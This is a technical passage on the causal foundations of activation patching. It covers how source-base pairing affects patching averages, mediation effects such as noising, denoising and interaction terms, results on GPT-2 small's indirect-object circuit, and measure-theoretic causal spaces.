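P(Y = 1) = Σ P(a, a′) · F(a, a′),

summed over all pairs. The factor F comes from the network, and ordinary do-interventions on A and Z are enough to find every value of it. The factor P(a, a′) comes from the experimenter, who decides which source goes with which base. So the coin discards no information about the network. It discards the experimenter's pairing.

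One can partly fix this within a single world by letting the inserted value depend on the base. The soft intervention Z = 1 − A gives the outputs of the experiment in which the bits always differ, and Z = A gives the outputs of the one in which they always agree. But these mechanisms are invented to stand in for the source run, and the rest of that run is missing from the causal model. This matters if the researcher wants to relate the patched run to the source run. In one experiment, Muratore and Mathis copied part of a language model's activity from one science question to another and found that the patched model gave the answer it had given on the source question in 94.8% of 589 pairs. That figure measures agreement between two runs, so a causal model with only one run cannot represent it.

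The choice of pairing does not always matter in practice. Muratore and Mathis also trained a method to find the directions in a small language model's activations that carry the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. They then repeated the training with the same bases and sources but shuffled the pairs. Accuracy fell from 89.94% to 89.87% when the training target was the model's own answer distribution, and from 91.40% to 90.06% when it was the correct counterfactual answer. Drawing the sources from a narrower pool lowered accuracy more, by 5.63 points.

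This doesn't conflict with the result for the example network. The shuffling changed the examples the method learned from, and every new pair came with its own target. If a rule is true of every pair, a researcher can learn it from many different pairings. In the example network, however, the coupling changes the quantity the researcher reports.

A pairing rule that looks harmless can determine the coupling. Muratore and Mathis pair prompts at random but never use a prompt as its own source. With hundreds of prompts, this is nearly the same as drawing the base and source independently. With only the two inputs of the example network, the same rule forces the base and source to differ every time, and the average of Y drops from one half to 0.

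### Two worlds with the same noise

A defender of Pearl's framework can answer that do is only one part of it. The top rung of the ladder has a rule for joint statements about several submodels. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, restate it from Pearl's textbook. In slightly different letters, it is

P(Yₓ = y, Wᵥ = w) = Σᵤ P(u) · 1[Yₓ(u) = y] · 1[Wᵥ(u) = w].

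The parts are as follows.

- Yₓ is the variable Y in the submodel for do(X = x), and Wᵥ is the variable W in the submodel for do(V = v). W may be the same variable as Y, and V the same as X.
- u is one complete setting of the noise, and P(u) is its probability.
- Yₓ(u) and Wᵥ(u), the potential responses, are the values of Y and W in their respective submodels when the noise is u.
- 1[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The product of the two is therefore 1 only for settings of the noise that make both statements true.
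- The sum adds up the probabilities of those settings.

The same u appears in both brackets, which ties the two worlds together. The interventions may be incompatible. For example, no single run can have both Z = 0 and Z = 1, but the formula still assigns a probability to what would happen under each.

In the example network, suppose a fair coin U chooses the input. If U is 0, Y would be 1 under do(Z = 0) and 0 under do(Z = 1). If U is 1, the two values swap. So Y is 1 with probability one half in each submodel, but the probability that it is 1 in both is 0. The two interventional distributions alone allow this probability to be anything from 0 to one half. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) states the general relationship, which is that a counterfactual distribution covers several parallel worlds and the interventional distributions are its marginals,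 each covering one world. The complaint therefore applies to the do-operator but not to Pearl's whole theory, which does relate worlds to one another.

The rule needs the mechanisms, not just probabilities. Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, illustrate this with a party. Bob attends 90% of the time when Ann does, and stays away 90% of the time when she stays away. Tonight neither of them is there, and we want to know whether Bob would have come if Ann had. If the exceptions to his usual pattern are due to things like illness or a deadline, he would have come with probability 90%. But if they occur only because he is occasionally angry with Ann and then does the opposite of what she does, he would certainly have come, because his absence tonight matches hers and so shows that he isn't angry. Both explanations fit the same percentages. Balke and Pearl also show how to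 compute the range of answers consistent with such percentages, which here is about 89% to 100%.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) extends the point to AI systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions. Its example is a boat in an unknown current. Even perfect predictions of where boats end up do not determine where this boat, in this current, would have gone if it had steered differently. Researchers who study a neural network do not have this problem, because they have the functions the network computes.

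In 1994 Balke and Pearl also turned the shared-noise rule into a diagram, the twin network. As *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) explains, its attraction is practical, because inferring the noise by abduction can take a great deal of computation. One draws the causal model twice, marks the variables of the second copy with asterisks, and connects both copies to the same noise. The intervention goes into the second copy and the observations go into the first. An ordinary probability calculation on the combined diagram then gives the counterfactual. For the example network and do(Z = 0), the twin network is

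A = U,  Z = A,  S = A,  Y = 1 − ReLU(Z − S) − ReLU(S − Z);

A\* = U,  Z\* = 0,  S\* = A\*,  Y\* = 1 − ReLU(Z\* − S\*) − ReLU(S\* − Z\*).

Two copies are not the limit. *Approximating Counterfactual Bounds while Fusing Observational, Biased and Randomised Data Sources* (2023) mentions later structures that contain more.

Pearl's framework can also express the act of copying a value from one world into another. The notation Y(a, Z(a′)) stands for the value Y would take if the input were a and Z had the value it would have had if the input were a′. This is a nested counterfactual, the kind of expression that statisticians use to define direct and indirect effects. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) includes a theorem for removing the nesting. The idea is to go through the possible values of the inner variable one at a time:

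P(Y(a, Z(a′)) = y) = Σ_z P(Y(a, z) = y, Z(a′) = z).

Every intervention on the right-hand side sets variables to constants, so the shared-noise formula applies. For a = 1 and a′ = 0, Z(0) and Y(1, 0) are both 0 with probability 1, so the patched output is 0, as in the run worked by hand.

### One graph for each intervention

Some statisticians avoid joint statements about different worlds on principle. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that critics such as Philip Dawid consider it unscientific to make claims about outcomes that nobody can measure together. *Single World Intervention Graphs* (Richardson and Robins, 2013) keeps counterfactuals but limits each diagram to a single intervention.

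A single-world intervention graph splits the variable that the experimenter sets into two halves. One half keeps the incoming arrows and represents the value the variable would have had without the intervention. The other half is a constant and gets the outgoing arrows. If we split Z in the example network for the intervention Z = 0, the first half still equals A, but the output unit receives the constant 0. Y becomes Y(z = 0), the output under the intervention. Y(z = 1) appears in a separate graph for the intervention Z = 1, and no graph contains both outputs.

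Richardson and Robins say that the omission is deliberate. Even a randomised experiment can't show how many patients would recover both with and without a drug, because that depends on the coupling between the two outcomes. Under Pearl's standard assumption that the noise terms are independent, twin networks imply many statements of this kind that no experiment could check. They are also harder to read, because some of their variables determine others, and the usual graphical test for independence can then miss independences. Richardson and Robins suspect that this led Pearl to a wrong conclusion about one of Robins's methods.

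Their caution applies much less to a deterministic network, because researchers can rerun it on the same input with Z set first to 0 and then to 1. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls a counterfactual distribution realizable if physical operations can produce samples from it, including the dependence between different counterfactuals about the same unit. Under the experimental abilities the paper assumes, a distribution is realizable exactly when it does not require conflicting versions of the same mechanism. Y(z = 0) and Y(z = 1) conflict within one run because the output unit cannot receive both values of Z at once. But the criterion is meant for units that go through the process only once, and researchers can run a stored network as many times as they like.

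For patching, the single-world graphs contain all the information about the network that the average requires, but not the probabilities of the pairs. The graph for Z = 0 still includes the input A, so it shows that Y(z = 0) is 1 when A is 0 and 0 when A is 1. The graph for Z = 1 gives the other two values of F.

### Where the second input comes from

Twin networks do not supply those probabilities either. We have been treating the input as noise, with A = U, and both halves of a twin network share U, so A\* always equals A. Copying Z from the first half into the second therefore inserts the value Z\* would have had anyway, and Y\* is always 1. This is the experiment in which base and source always agree. The independent coin reproduced only the experiment in which base and source are independent. Neither the twin network nor the coin covers the experiment in which they always differ.

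Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, trace the restriction to the definition of an SCM counterfactual. The worlds share the values of all the noise variables and every equation that has not been intervened on, so they are as similar as they can be given the intervention. This is the right rule for a question about a patient, because we want to know about the same patient on the same day. But in a patching experiment, the researcher usually chooses a source that differs from the base, and applying the shared-noise rule to the input would make the experiment pointless.

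One remedy is to set both inputs by intervention, with A = a in the base world and A = a′ in the source world, as the nested counterfactual Y(a, Z(a′)) does. Both settings override U, so the noise no longer forces the inputs to agree, and the counterfactual has the right value for every pair. But the model doesn't specify how often each pair occurs. It has a distribution only over single inputs, so the researcher has to add one over pairs.

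Another way is to put both runs into one larger SCM, with a noise term for each input:

A₁ = U₁,  Z₁ = A₁,  S₁ = A₁;

A₂ = U₂,  Z₂ = Z₁,  S₂ = A₂,  Y₂ = 1 − ReLU(Z₂ − S₂) − ReLU(S₂ − Z₂).

The first line is the source run, without its output, and the second is the patched run. The patch is now a soft intervention that replaces Z₂ = A₂ with Z₂ = Z₁, and it takes place in a single world of the larger model. A joint distribution over U₁ and U₂ can make the inputs agree, differ or vary independently. Nothing in Pearl's framework forbids this. But the joint distribution is again an addition, since the SCM of the original network has only one input and cannot say how two of them go together. (The counterfactual spaces of Park and colleagues make the coupling part of the definition, and allow anything from independent worlds to fully synchronised ones.)

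The post's complaint therefore holds only in a narrower form. A do-intervention fully describes a patched run on a known pair of inputs, and Pearl's theory can relate that run to others. But neither the network's interventional distributions nor the shared-noise rule can determine an average over pairs, because that average also depends on how the researcher matched sources to bases. In the example network, patching Z changes the output in none, half or all of the runs, depending only on the matching.

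## Patching effects as nested counterfactuals

For a known pair of inputs, a patched run has one output. To score the patched component, researchers compare this output with that of another run, and different comparisons give different scores. The names for these scores come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and a part that does not. Mueller and colleagues base their survey of interpretability on this framework, with the network's input as the treatment and its components as mediators.

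### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The total effect compares recovery with and without the drug and lets aspirin intake vary. For the direct effect, each patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, each patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. The aspirin dose can't be the same for everybody, because it has to match what each patient would have taken in the other situation. Pearl adds that holding variables constant can't isolate an indirect effect, because the direct path contains no variable to hold.

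In a network, the input takes the place of the drug and Z the place of aspirin. Let a be the input of interest and a′ a baseline. As before, Y(a, Z(a′)) is the output on a with Z taken from the run on a′. The effects below are defined for one pair of inputs, and researchers average them over many pairs.

- Total effect: TE = Y(a) − Y(a′)
- Pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a′, Z(a)) − Y(a′)
- Pure direct effect: PDE = Y(a, Z(a′)) − Y(a′)
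- Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, Z(a′))

Both indirect effects measure how the output changes when Z is switched from its value on a′ to its value on a. The rest of the network runs on a′ for PIE and on a for NIE.

Writers use "natural indirect effect" for both effects. Pearl's definition keeps the treatment at the baseline, so his natural indirect effect is the PIE in this list. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, calls that quantity the pure indirect effect and shows that what researchers often take for the indirect effect also contains an interaction. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, note the conflicting usage and adopt VanderWeele's terms, which are also the ones in the list above. Anyone comparing numbers from two papers has to check which input the patched run used, because the two effects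 can have opposite signs.

Interpretability researchers call the two experiments noising and denoising. They call one input clean, usually a prompt on which the model shows the behaviour they want to explain, and the other corrupted. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines noising as running the model on the clean input and replacing a component's activation with its value from the corrupted run, and denoising as running the model on the corrupted input and restoring the component to its clean value. When a is the clean input, noising measures NIE and denoising measures PIE.

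The experimenter chooses which prompt to call "clean" and which to call "corrupted". Swapping the labels turns a noising run into a denoising run and changes the sign of its effect, although the network does the same computation. Often one prompt is the obvious choice for "clean", such as when only one contains the pattern under study, but for a pair like "the manager" and "the managers", either prompt could be the clean one.

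### The interaction between a component and its bypass

Noising and denoising would agree if changing Z made the same difference whatever the bypass carried. The gap between them is

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, Z(a′)) − Y(a′, Z(a)) + Y(a′).

VanderWeele's name for this quantity is the mediated interaction. Rearranging the definitions gives

NIE = PIE + INT and TE = PIE + PDE + INT.

Calculating INT takes four runs, an ordinary run on each input and a patched run in each direction. For the example network with a = 1 and a′ = 0, the outputs are:

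| | Z as on input 0 | Z as on input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Run on input 0** | 1 | 0 |
| **Run on input 1** | 0 | 1 |

The effects follow by subtraction.

| Effect | Calculation | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TE | 1 − 1 | 0 | Changing the input from 0 to 1 leaves the output as it was |
| PIE | 0 − 1 | −1 | With the bypass at 0, changing Z from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1 |
| PDE | 0 − 1 | −1 | With Z at 0, changing the bypass from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1 |
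| INT | 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 | 2 | Making both changes gives an output 2 higher than the separate effects predict |
| NIE | 1 − 0 | 1 | With the bypass at 1, changing Z from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 |

So the same change in Z lowers the output in one run and raises it in the other, because the output unit compares Z with S and the effect of Z therefore depends entirely on S. A researcher who used only denoising would report that Z works against the output, and one who used only noising would report that Z supports it, even though both measured correctly.

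The interaction of 2 is also the coefficient of aa′ in the earlier formula for the patched output, 1 − a − a′ + 2aa′. The average depends on the coupling because of this product term.

Other output units would give different patterns. In the next table, Z and S are still copies of the input and only the rule for Y changes, again with a = 1 and a′ = 0.

| Rule for Y | TE | PIE (denoising) | PDE | INT | NIE (noising) |
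|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if Z and S are both 1 (AND) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 if at least one of them is 1 (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Z + S | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if Z equals S (the example network) | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Denoising misses Z under the AND rule, because restoring only one input to an AND unit does not restore its output. Noising misses Z under the OR rule, because S alone keeps the output at 1. Pearl's hypothetical patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug illustrates the AND rule, because the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin does nothing alone, neither the direct nor the indirect route has any effect without the other, and the whole benefit comes from their interaction.

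*How to use and interpret activation patching* had already traced differences between noising and denoising to AND and OR structures. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that standard methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, often detect OR structures only partially. To address this, it combines noising with denoising. The table shows that using both is enough to tell the first three rules apart.

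### Why medicine needs an extra assumption

In medicine it is hard even to estimate Y(a, M(a′)), where M is the mediator. Removing the nesting as before gives its average over a population:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σₘ E[Y(a, m) | M(a′) = m] · P(M(a′) = m).

A trial that assigns treatment a′ at random shows how often the mediator takes each value m under a′. A second trial that assigns both the treatment and the mediator at random shows the average of Y(a, m) over everyone. But the formula requires the average of Y(a, m) among the people whose mediator would have been m under a′, and nobody can identify those people in the group that received a.

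Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, examine the usual solution, which is to assume that Y(a, m) is statistically independent of M(a′), so that the average over everybody can replace the average over the unknown group. This assumption is called cross-world independence because the two quantities belong to worlds with different treatments. No ordinary trial can test it, because no one is both treated and untreated. Andrews and Didelez cite an older observation that a check would require a "crossover trial without carryover effects", in which one would observe a person under one treatment, return everything to its earlier state, and observe the same person under the other.

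The assumption can fail even when every check within a single world succeeds. Andrews and Didelez imagine a study of whether knee replacement improves quality of life by letting people walk faster. Suppose a gene damages the knee joint and slows walking in people who have no surgery. An artificial joint removes this influence, but the same gene makes surgical scars more likely, and scars lower quality of life. People who would have walked slowly without surgery are then more likely to have a low quality of life after it, for reasons unrelated to walking speed. The gene does not affect both walking speed and quality of life in either world, so looking for common causes within each world would not reveal the problem.

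They calculated the resulting error for 327,680 combinations of parameters. When quality of life was a yes-or-no measure, the standard formula for the direct effect was off by up to 0.04, a relative difference of almost 70%. Without the assumption, the data in that case could only place the direct effect between −0.424 and 0.566.

A second obstacle arises when a variable lies on both the route under study and another route that bypasses it. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) determined which effects along chosen paths can be recovered from experiments. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) restates their criterion. A variable L that the treatment affects directly is a "recanting witness" if it has one route to the outcome inside the chosen set of paths and another outside it. The name refers to a witness who changes their testimony, because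 isolating the chosen paths would require L to take its treated value on one route and its untreated value on the other. If there are no hidden variables and the noise terms are independent, the effect is recoverable exactly when no such witness exists. Measuring L does not help, because the effect depends on the joint distribution of L(a) and L(a′), and a study observes only one of them for each person.

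Some special mechanisms are exceptions. In a linear model, for instance, the treatment shifts L by the same amount for everyone, so L(a) determines L(a′). In general, medical statisticians still need assumptions about pairs of worlds. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) builds on a result for two successive mediators that again assumes cross-world independence.

### What changes when researchers can rerun the case

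Neither obstacle applies to a stored network, because a researcher can rerun it. The run on a′ doesn't change the weights, so two runs amount to the crossover trial that researchers can't carry out in medicine. The patched run gives Y(a, Z(a′)) exactly, without any independence assumption.

The same goes for recanting witnesses. When we sent a copied value of Z to R₂ but not to R₁, Z was a recanting witness for the path through R₂, because it had its source value on the connection to R₂ and its base value on the connection to R₁. Nobody could observe this combination in a patient, but we could produce it in the network with one more run.

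Such witnesses are everywhere in transformers. Each attention head reads from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. The information the head reads also continues along the stream without passing through the head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore note that every component has a bypass by construction, and that some earlier state of the stream feeds both the component and the bypass.

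So the problem of estimation is gone, apart from the choice of prompts to average over. The problem of interpretation is still there. Once we have all four outputs, we must decide whether INT belongs to the component, and the outputs don't settle that. In the example network, there are two ways to divide the total effect of 0 between the two routes:

TE = NIE + PDE = 1 + (−1),

TE = PIE + (PDE + INT) = (−1) + 1.

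The first division assigns +1 to the route through Z and −1 to the bypass, and the second reverses the signs. Both are arithmetically correct, and no further run of the network could give a reason to prefer one over the other. They differ because the first assigns the interaction to Z and the second assigns it to the bypass.

### How much the two rankings differ

Researchers commonly use patching scores to rank components and keep the highest-scoring ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether the choice between NIE and PIE affects the ranking of attention heads. They used five tasks and models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and ran every patch in full instead of estimating effects from gradients. For each task and model, they calculated the rank correlation between the NIE and PIE rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are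 unrelated.

In the indirect object task, from *Interpretability in the Wild*, the model has to name the person who received John's ring. In the year task, the model completes the end year of a period, as in "from the year 1732 to the year 17", and that year should be later than the start.

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switched between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
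| Indirect object | The names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Year | Start of the period changed | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | New names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | New names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Year | Start of the period changed | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

A fourth task, on gender bias, gave a correlation of 0.603 in GPT-2 small. Different tasks involve different mechanisms, so the table as a whole can't show that the prompts cause the disagreement. The two rows for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small are better evidence, since only the corrupted prompt changes between them and the correlation falls from 0.919 to 0.509.

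Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and δ_B the change in what the bypass carries. The four runs then put the residual stream at four points, the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. Let Ψ be the function that the rest of the network applies to the stream to produce the output. If Ψ is smooth, then

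INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (the largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram).

For example, if Ψ(x) = x², the starting value is 0, and the component and the bypass each add 1, then the four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 4, so INT = 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. This equals the product of the two changes and the second derivative of x², which is 2 everywhere: 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. If each adds only one half, the outputs are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, and INT falls to 0.5.

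INT is therefore 0 if the component or the bypass doesn't change between the inputs, if the rest of the network is affine over the parallelogram, or if the effects of the two changes add. Any of these conditions also makes INT 0 in a ReLU network. The curvature formula doesn't hold there, because ReLU has a kink at 0, and in the example network the interaction comes from those kinks.

When two prompts are nearly alike, both changes are usually small, and so is the bound. This fits Jesse Vig and colleagues' 2020 study, which assumed no interaction and found the two indirect effects nearly equal on sentences that differed only in a pronoun. The bound is only an upper limit, so two very different prompts can still give a small interaction. A small change in the prompt can also produce a sizable interaction if Ψ is sharply curved.

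The same reasoning raises a doubt about a popular kind of benchmark. Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance and can check whether their methods find it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these transformers. In 99, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was still 0 in nearly half of the cases where a patch changed the output.

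A compiled transformer keeps each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only where an operation combines the patched variable with something else that the corruption changes, for example by comparing two counts. The example network has such an operation, but most of the compiled programs don't. A method could pass these tests and still rank components badly in a trained model, where interactions are large.

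### The heads that move names

The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small is good for studying interactions because *Interpretability in the Wild* had already identified the roles of its 26 attention heads, partly by disabling whole groups of them. Name mover heads copy the right name to the output, and negative name movers push towards the wrong one. Duplicate token, previous token and induction heads detect that a name has occurred twice and pass its position to the S-inhibition heads, which the name movers rely on. Another eight heads are backup name movers, which noticeably affected the output after the researchers disabled the name movers.

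Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt used new names, none of them repeated. They measured the output as a difference of logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words, so a positive effect favours the right name. The label L9H9, for example, means head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0. The ranks are out of all 144 heads in the model.

| Head | Role | PIE | Rank by PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by NIE |
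|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 1 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | 2 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 4 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | 12 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 128 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 1 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 144 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 |

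L9H9 has the largest PIE of any head. Patching its output from the clean prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt raises the logit difference by 2.575. Removing that output from a run on the clean prompt lowers the difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the model compensates for most of the loss, as in the OR rule. L9H6 is a more extreme case, ranking second by PIE and third from last by NIE. Judging by noising alone, one might conclude that this name mover harms the model.

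The heads that detect repetition show the opposite pattern. Their PIE is close to 0 because their signal is useless when the other heads are processing a prompt without a repeated name. Almost all their NIE is interaction, as under the AND rule. All nine of these heads rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 does by PIE. Switching from noising to denoising would therefore pick up the name movers but miss the heads they depend on.

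For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across the 1,000 pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean, so the mean is a poor guide to a head's effect on any particular prompt.

### Patching several components at once

Researchers use scores for single heads to select whole circuits, and then test a circuit by patching many heads together. Let Y(C) be the output on the clean input when every component in a set C has its corrupted value, and let Y(∅) be the unpatched output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

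Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T).

The first sum runs over the components M in C, and the second over all subsets T of C with at least two members. The new term, xINT, is the cross-interaction. For two components it is

xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅),

the amount by which either component's NIE changes once the other has its corrupted value. Since each NIE is itself a PIE plus an INT, the joint effect consists of pure effects, individual interactions and cross-interactions.

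In the example network with clean input 1 and corrupted input 0, patching Z alone or S alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has an NIE of 1. Patching both leaves the output at 1 because Z and S agree again. The cross-interaction is 0 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, and the joint effect is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The number of interaction terms grows quickly with the number of components. A set of 26 heads has 325 pairs and about 67 million subsets with two or more members, so nobody can measure all the terms for a realistic circuit.

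Even so, one can treat a large group as a single component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave all 26 heads of the circuit their corrupted values, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they did the same to all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with all heads patched than with the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

The decomposition explains how. With the circuit intact, patching the 118 other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so those heads help. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52, so once the circuit has its corrupted values, patching the other heads raises the logit difference by 1.08. In that case, they had been pushing towards the wrong name. The 1.44 is also a standard measure of how faithfully the circuit reproduces the model, where 0 would be perfect. It measures how much the other heads contribute when the circuit works, but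 does not show that their contribution reverses when the circuit fails.

Cross-interactions also test whether a negative INT marks a backup head. Four of the backup name movers behave much like name movers, and all four have a negative INT. If they were backing up the name movers, patching the name movers should raise these four heads' NIE, but for three of them it changes by at most 0.02. The clearest backup is another head, L10H2. Its INT is only −0.07, but its NIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers have their corrupted values. L11H2 switches from harming the model (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). A head's INT shows that its effect depends on the rest of the model, but doesn't show which part it depends on.

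Backup also occurs outside attention heads. In the year task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of two multilayer perceptrons with averages over other prompts. Replacing one alone lowered the score by 0.374, and replacing the other lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Scoring one component at a time therefore understates their combined effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) treats such cases as an instance of an old philosophical problem, in which an event has several sufficient causes.

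### Whether to remove the interaction

Choosing prompts that are nearly alike can reduce interactions, but it can also leave essential parts out of the circuit. In the indirect object task, noising and denoising almost agree when the corrupted prompt swaps the two names. However, a name still occurs twice in the swapped prompt, so the heads that detect repetition do much the same on both prompts, and patching them has little effect. All four induction heads would drop out of the top 26 by NIE, including L5H5, which ranks second with the other corrupted prompts.

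Ranking by PIE removes INT from the scores but misses the same kind of head, as the table of heads showed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting INT alongside the other scores. A large INT indicates that a head's importance depends on the prompt or on other heads, and its sign gives a first idea of how. They found that heads with the same role in the circuit mostly had similar combinations of PIE and INT.

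Their precedent comes from epidemiology, where statisticians have often treated mediated interaction as a nuisance. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that it can describe a real biological process. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, which can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, and the effect is a mediated interaction. Heavy radiation can cause infertility by damaging the gonads, but this damage is permanent and has its effect whether or not the radiation continues, so the effect is a pure indirect effect. Stopping the exposure helps only with the first kind of damage, so a doctor would want to know which kind a patient has.

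The analogy supports measuring INT, but it is less clear how much one can infer from it in an unfamiliar network. In GPT-2 small, researchers already knew what the heads did and could check the patterns against those roles. Vaidyanathan and colleagues caution that the components of other models may not have such distinct roles, in which case an interaction would reflect a mixture of several relationships. Even in this circuit, the repetition detectors and the negative name movers all have a positive INT, yet their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. It took patches to pairs of heads to find that patching an S-inhibition head makes the detectors less useful and the negative name movers less harmful.

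## Counterfactual probability spaces and counterfactual causal spaces

The counterfactual spaces of Park and colleagues can represent how a researcher pairs source and base inputs, which an SCM with a single input cannot. They build on ordinary probability theory instead of equations, adding a description of what happens when someone forces part of a system to take a value and a way to put several worlds into one model.

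### Adding interventions to probability

Most mathematicians use the definition of probability that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. A probability space consists of a set of outcomes, a collection of events and a probability measure. For one roll of a die, the outcomes are the numbers 1 to 6. An event is a set of outcomes, so "even" is the set {2, 4, 6}. The collection contains the opposite of each of its events, and for any sequence of its events, it contains the event that at least one of them happens. The measure P gives every event a number between 0 and 1. The set of all outcomes gets 1, and if several events exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities.

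A probability measure describes what one can expect to observe and how one observation bears on another, but it doesn't determine what would happen if somebody intervened. Park, Schölkopf and colleagues (2023), in *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality*, illustrate this with the altitude and temperature of a randomly chosen place. In their invented numbers, the average altitude is 1,000 metres, the average temperature is 10 °C, and the expected temperature falls by one degree for every 20 metres of height. If we observe that a place is at 12 °C, its expected altitude is 970 metres. But heating a place to 12 °C would not change its altitude, so its expected altitude would still be 1,000 metres. If somebody could set a place's altitude to 1,100 metres, its expected temperature would be 5 °C, the same as for places already at that height. Intervening therefore gives the same expectation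 as observing for altitude but not for temperature, and nobody could work this out from the joint distribution alone.

Their remedy is to add the missing facts to the model. A causal space is a probability space whose outcomes have several components, such as altitude and temperature, together with a causal kernel K_S for every set S of components. The kernel specifies what happens when somebody forces the components in S. For each setting s of those components, it contains a complete probability distribution over all the components, and K_S(s, B) is the probability of the event B under that distribution. The kernels must satisfy two axioms:

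1. Forcing nothing changes nothing. The kernel for the empty set of components is the original measure P.
2. Interventions succeed. If somebody sets the components in S to s, those components equal s with probability 1.

An experimenter may also draw the setting at random from a distribution Q. The new probability of B is then an average over the possible settings,

P′(B) = Σ Q(s) · K_S(s, B).

A hard intervention is the case in which Q puts all its probability on one setting.

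The components have to be separate quantities. If somebody makes a die land on 6, the probability of a 5 drops to 0 as a matter of logic, not causation, because one roll can't give both results. With separate components, such as altitude and temperature, changing one doesn't have to change the other, so a kernel can record whether it does.

In an SCM, we calculate the effect of an intervention by replacing an equation and solving the model. In a causal space, the modeller starts from the kernels, which is why *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) calls them "primitive". The kernels need not come from equations, and the definition of a causal space does not involve a causal diagram.

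Kernels also allow a finer classification of effects. In the example network with a fair coin choosing the input, Y is always 1. Forcing Z to 0 lowers the probability of Y = 1 to one half, which Park and colleagues call an active causal effect. Forcing the input A to 0 or 1 leaves Y at 1. But if Z is already held at 0, also forcing A to 1 lowers the probability of Y = 1 from one half to 0. A therefore has a dormant causal effect on Y, which appears only when another component is also forced. A component has no causal effect on an event if adding it to an intervention never changes that event's probability. Whether this condition holds depends on which components the model includes. In a model with only A and Y, A would have no causal effect on Y.

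### Several worlds in one probability space

In a counterfactual probability space, each outcome is a pair, with one entry for the factual world and one for the counterfactual world. The measure can be any probability measure on these pairs. The labels "factual" and "counterfactual" are only for convenience, since the definition is symmetric in the two worlds.

Summing the probabilities of pairs over the outcomes in one world gives the distribution in the other. The rest of the measure describes how the worlds vary together, which Park and colleagues describe as the information the worlds share. Their simplest example is a fair coin tossed in both worlds.

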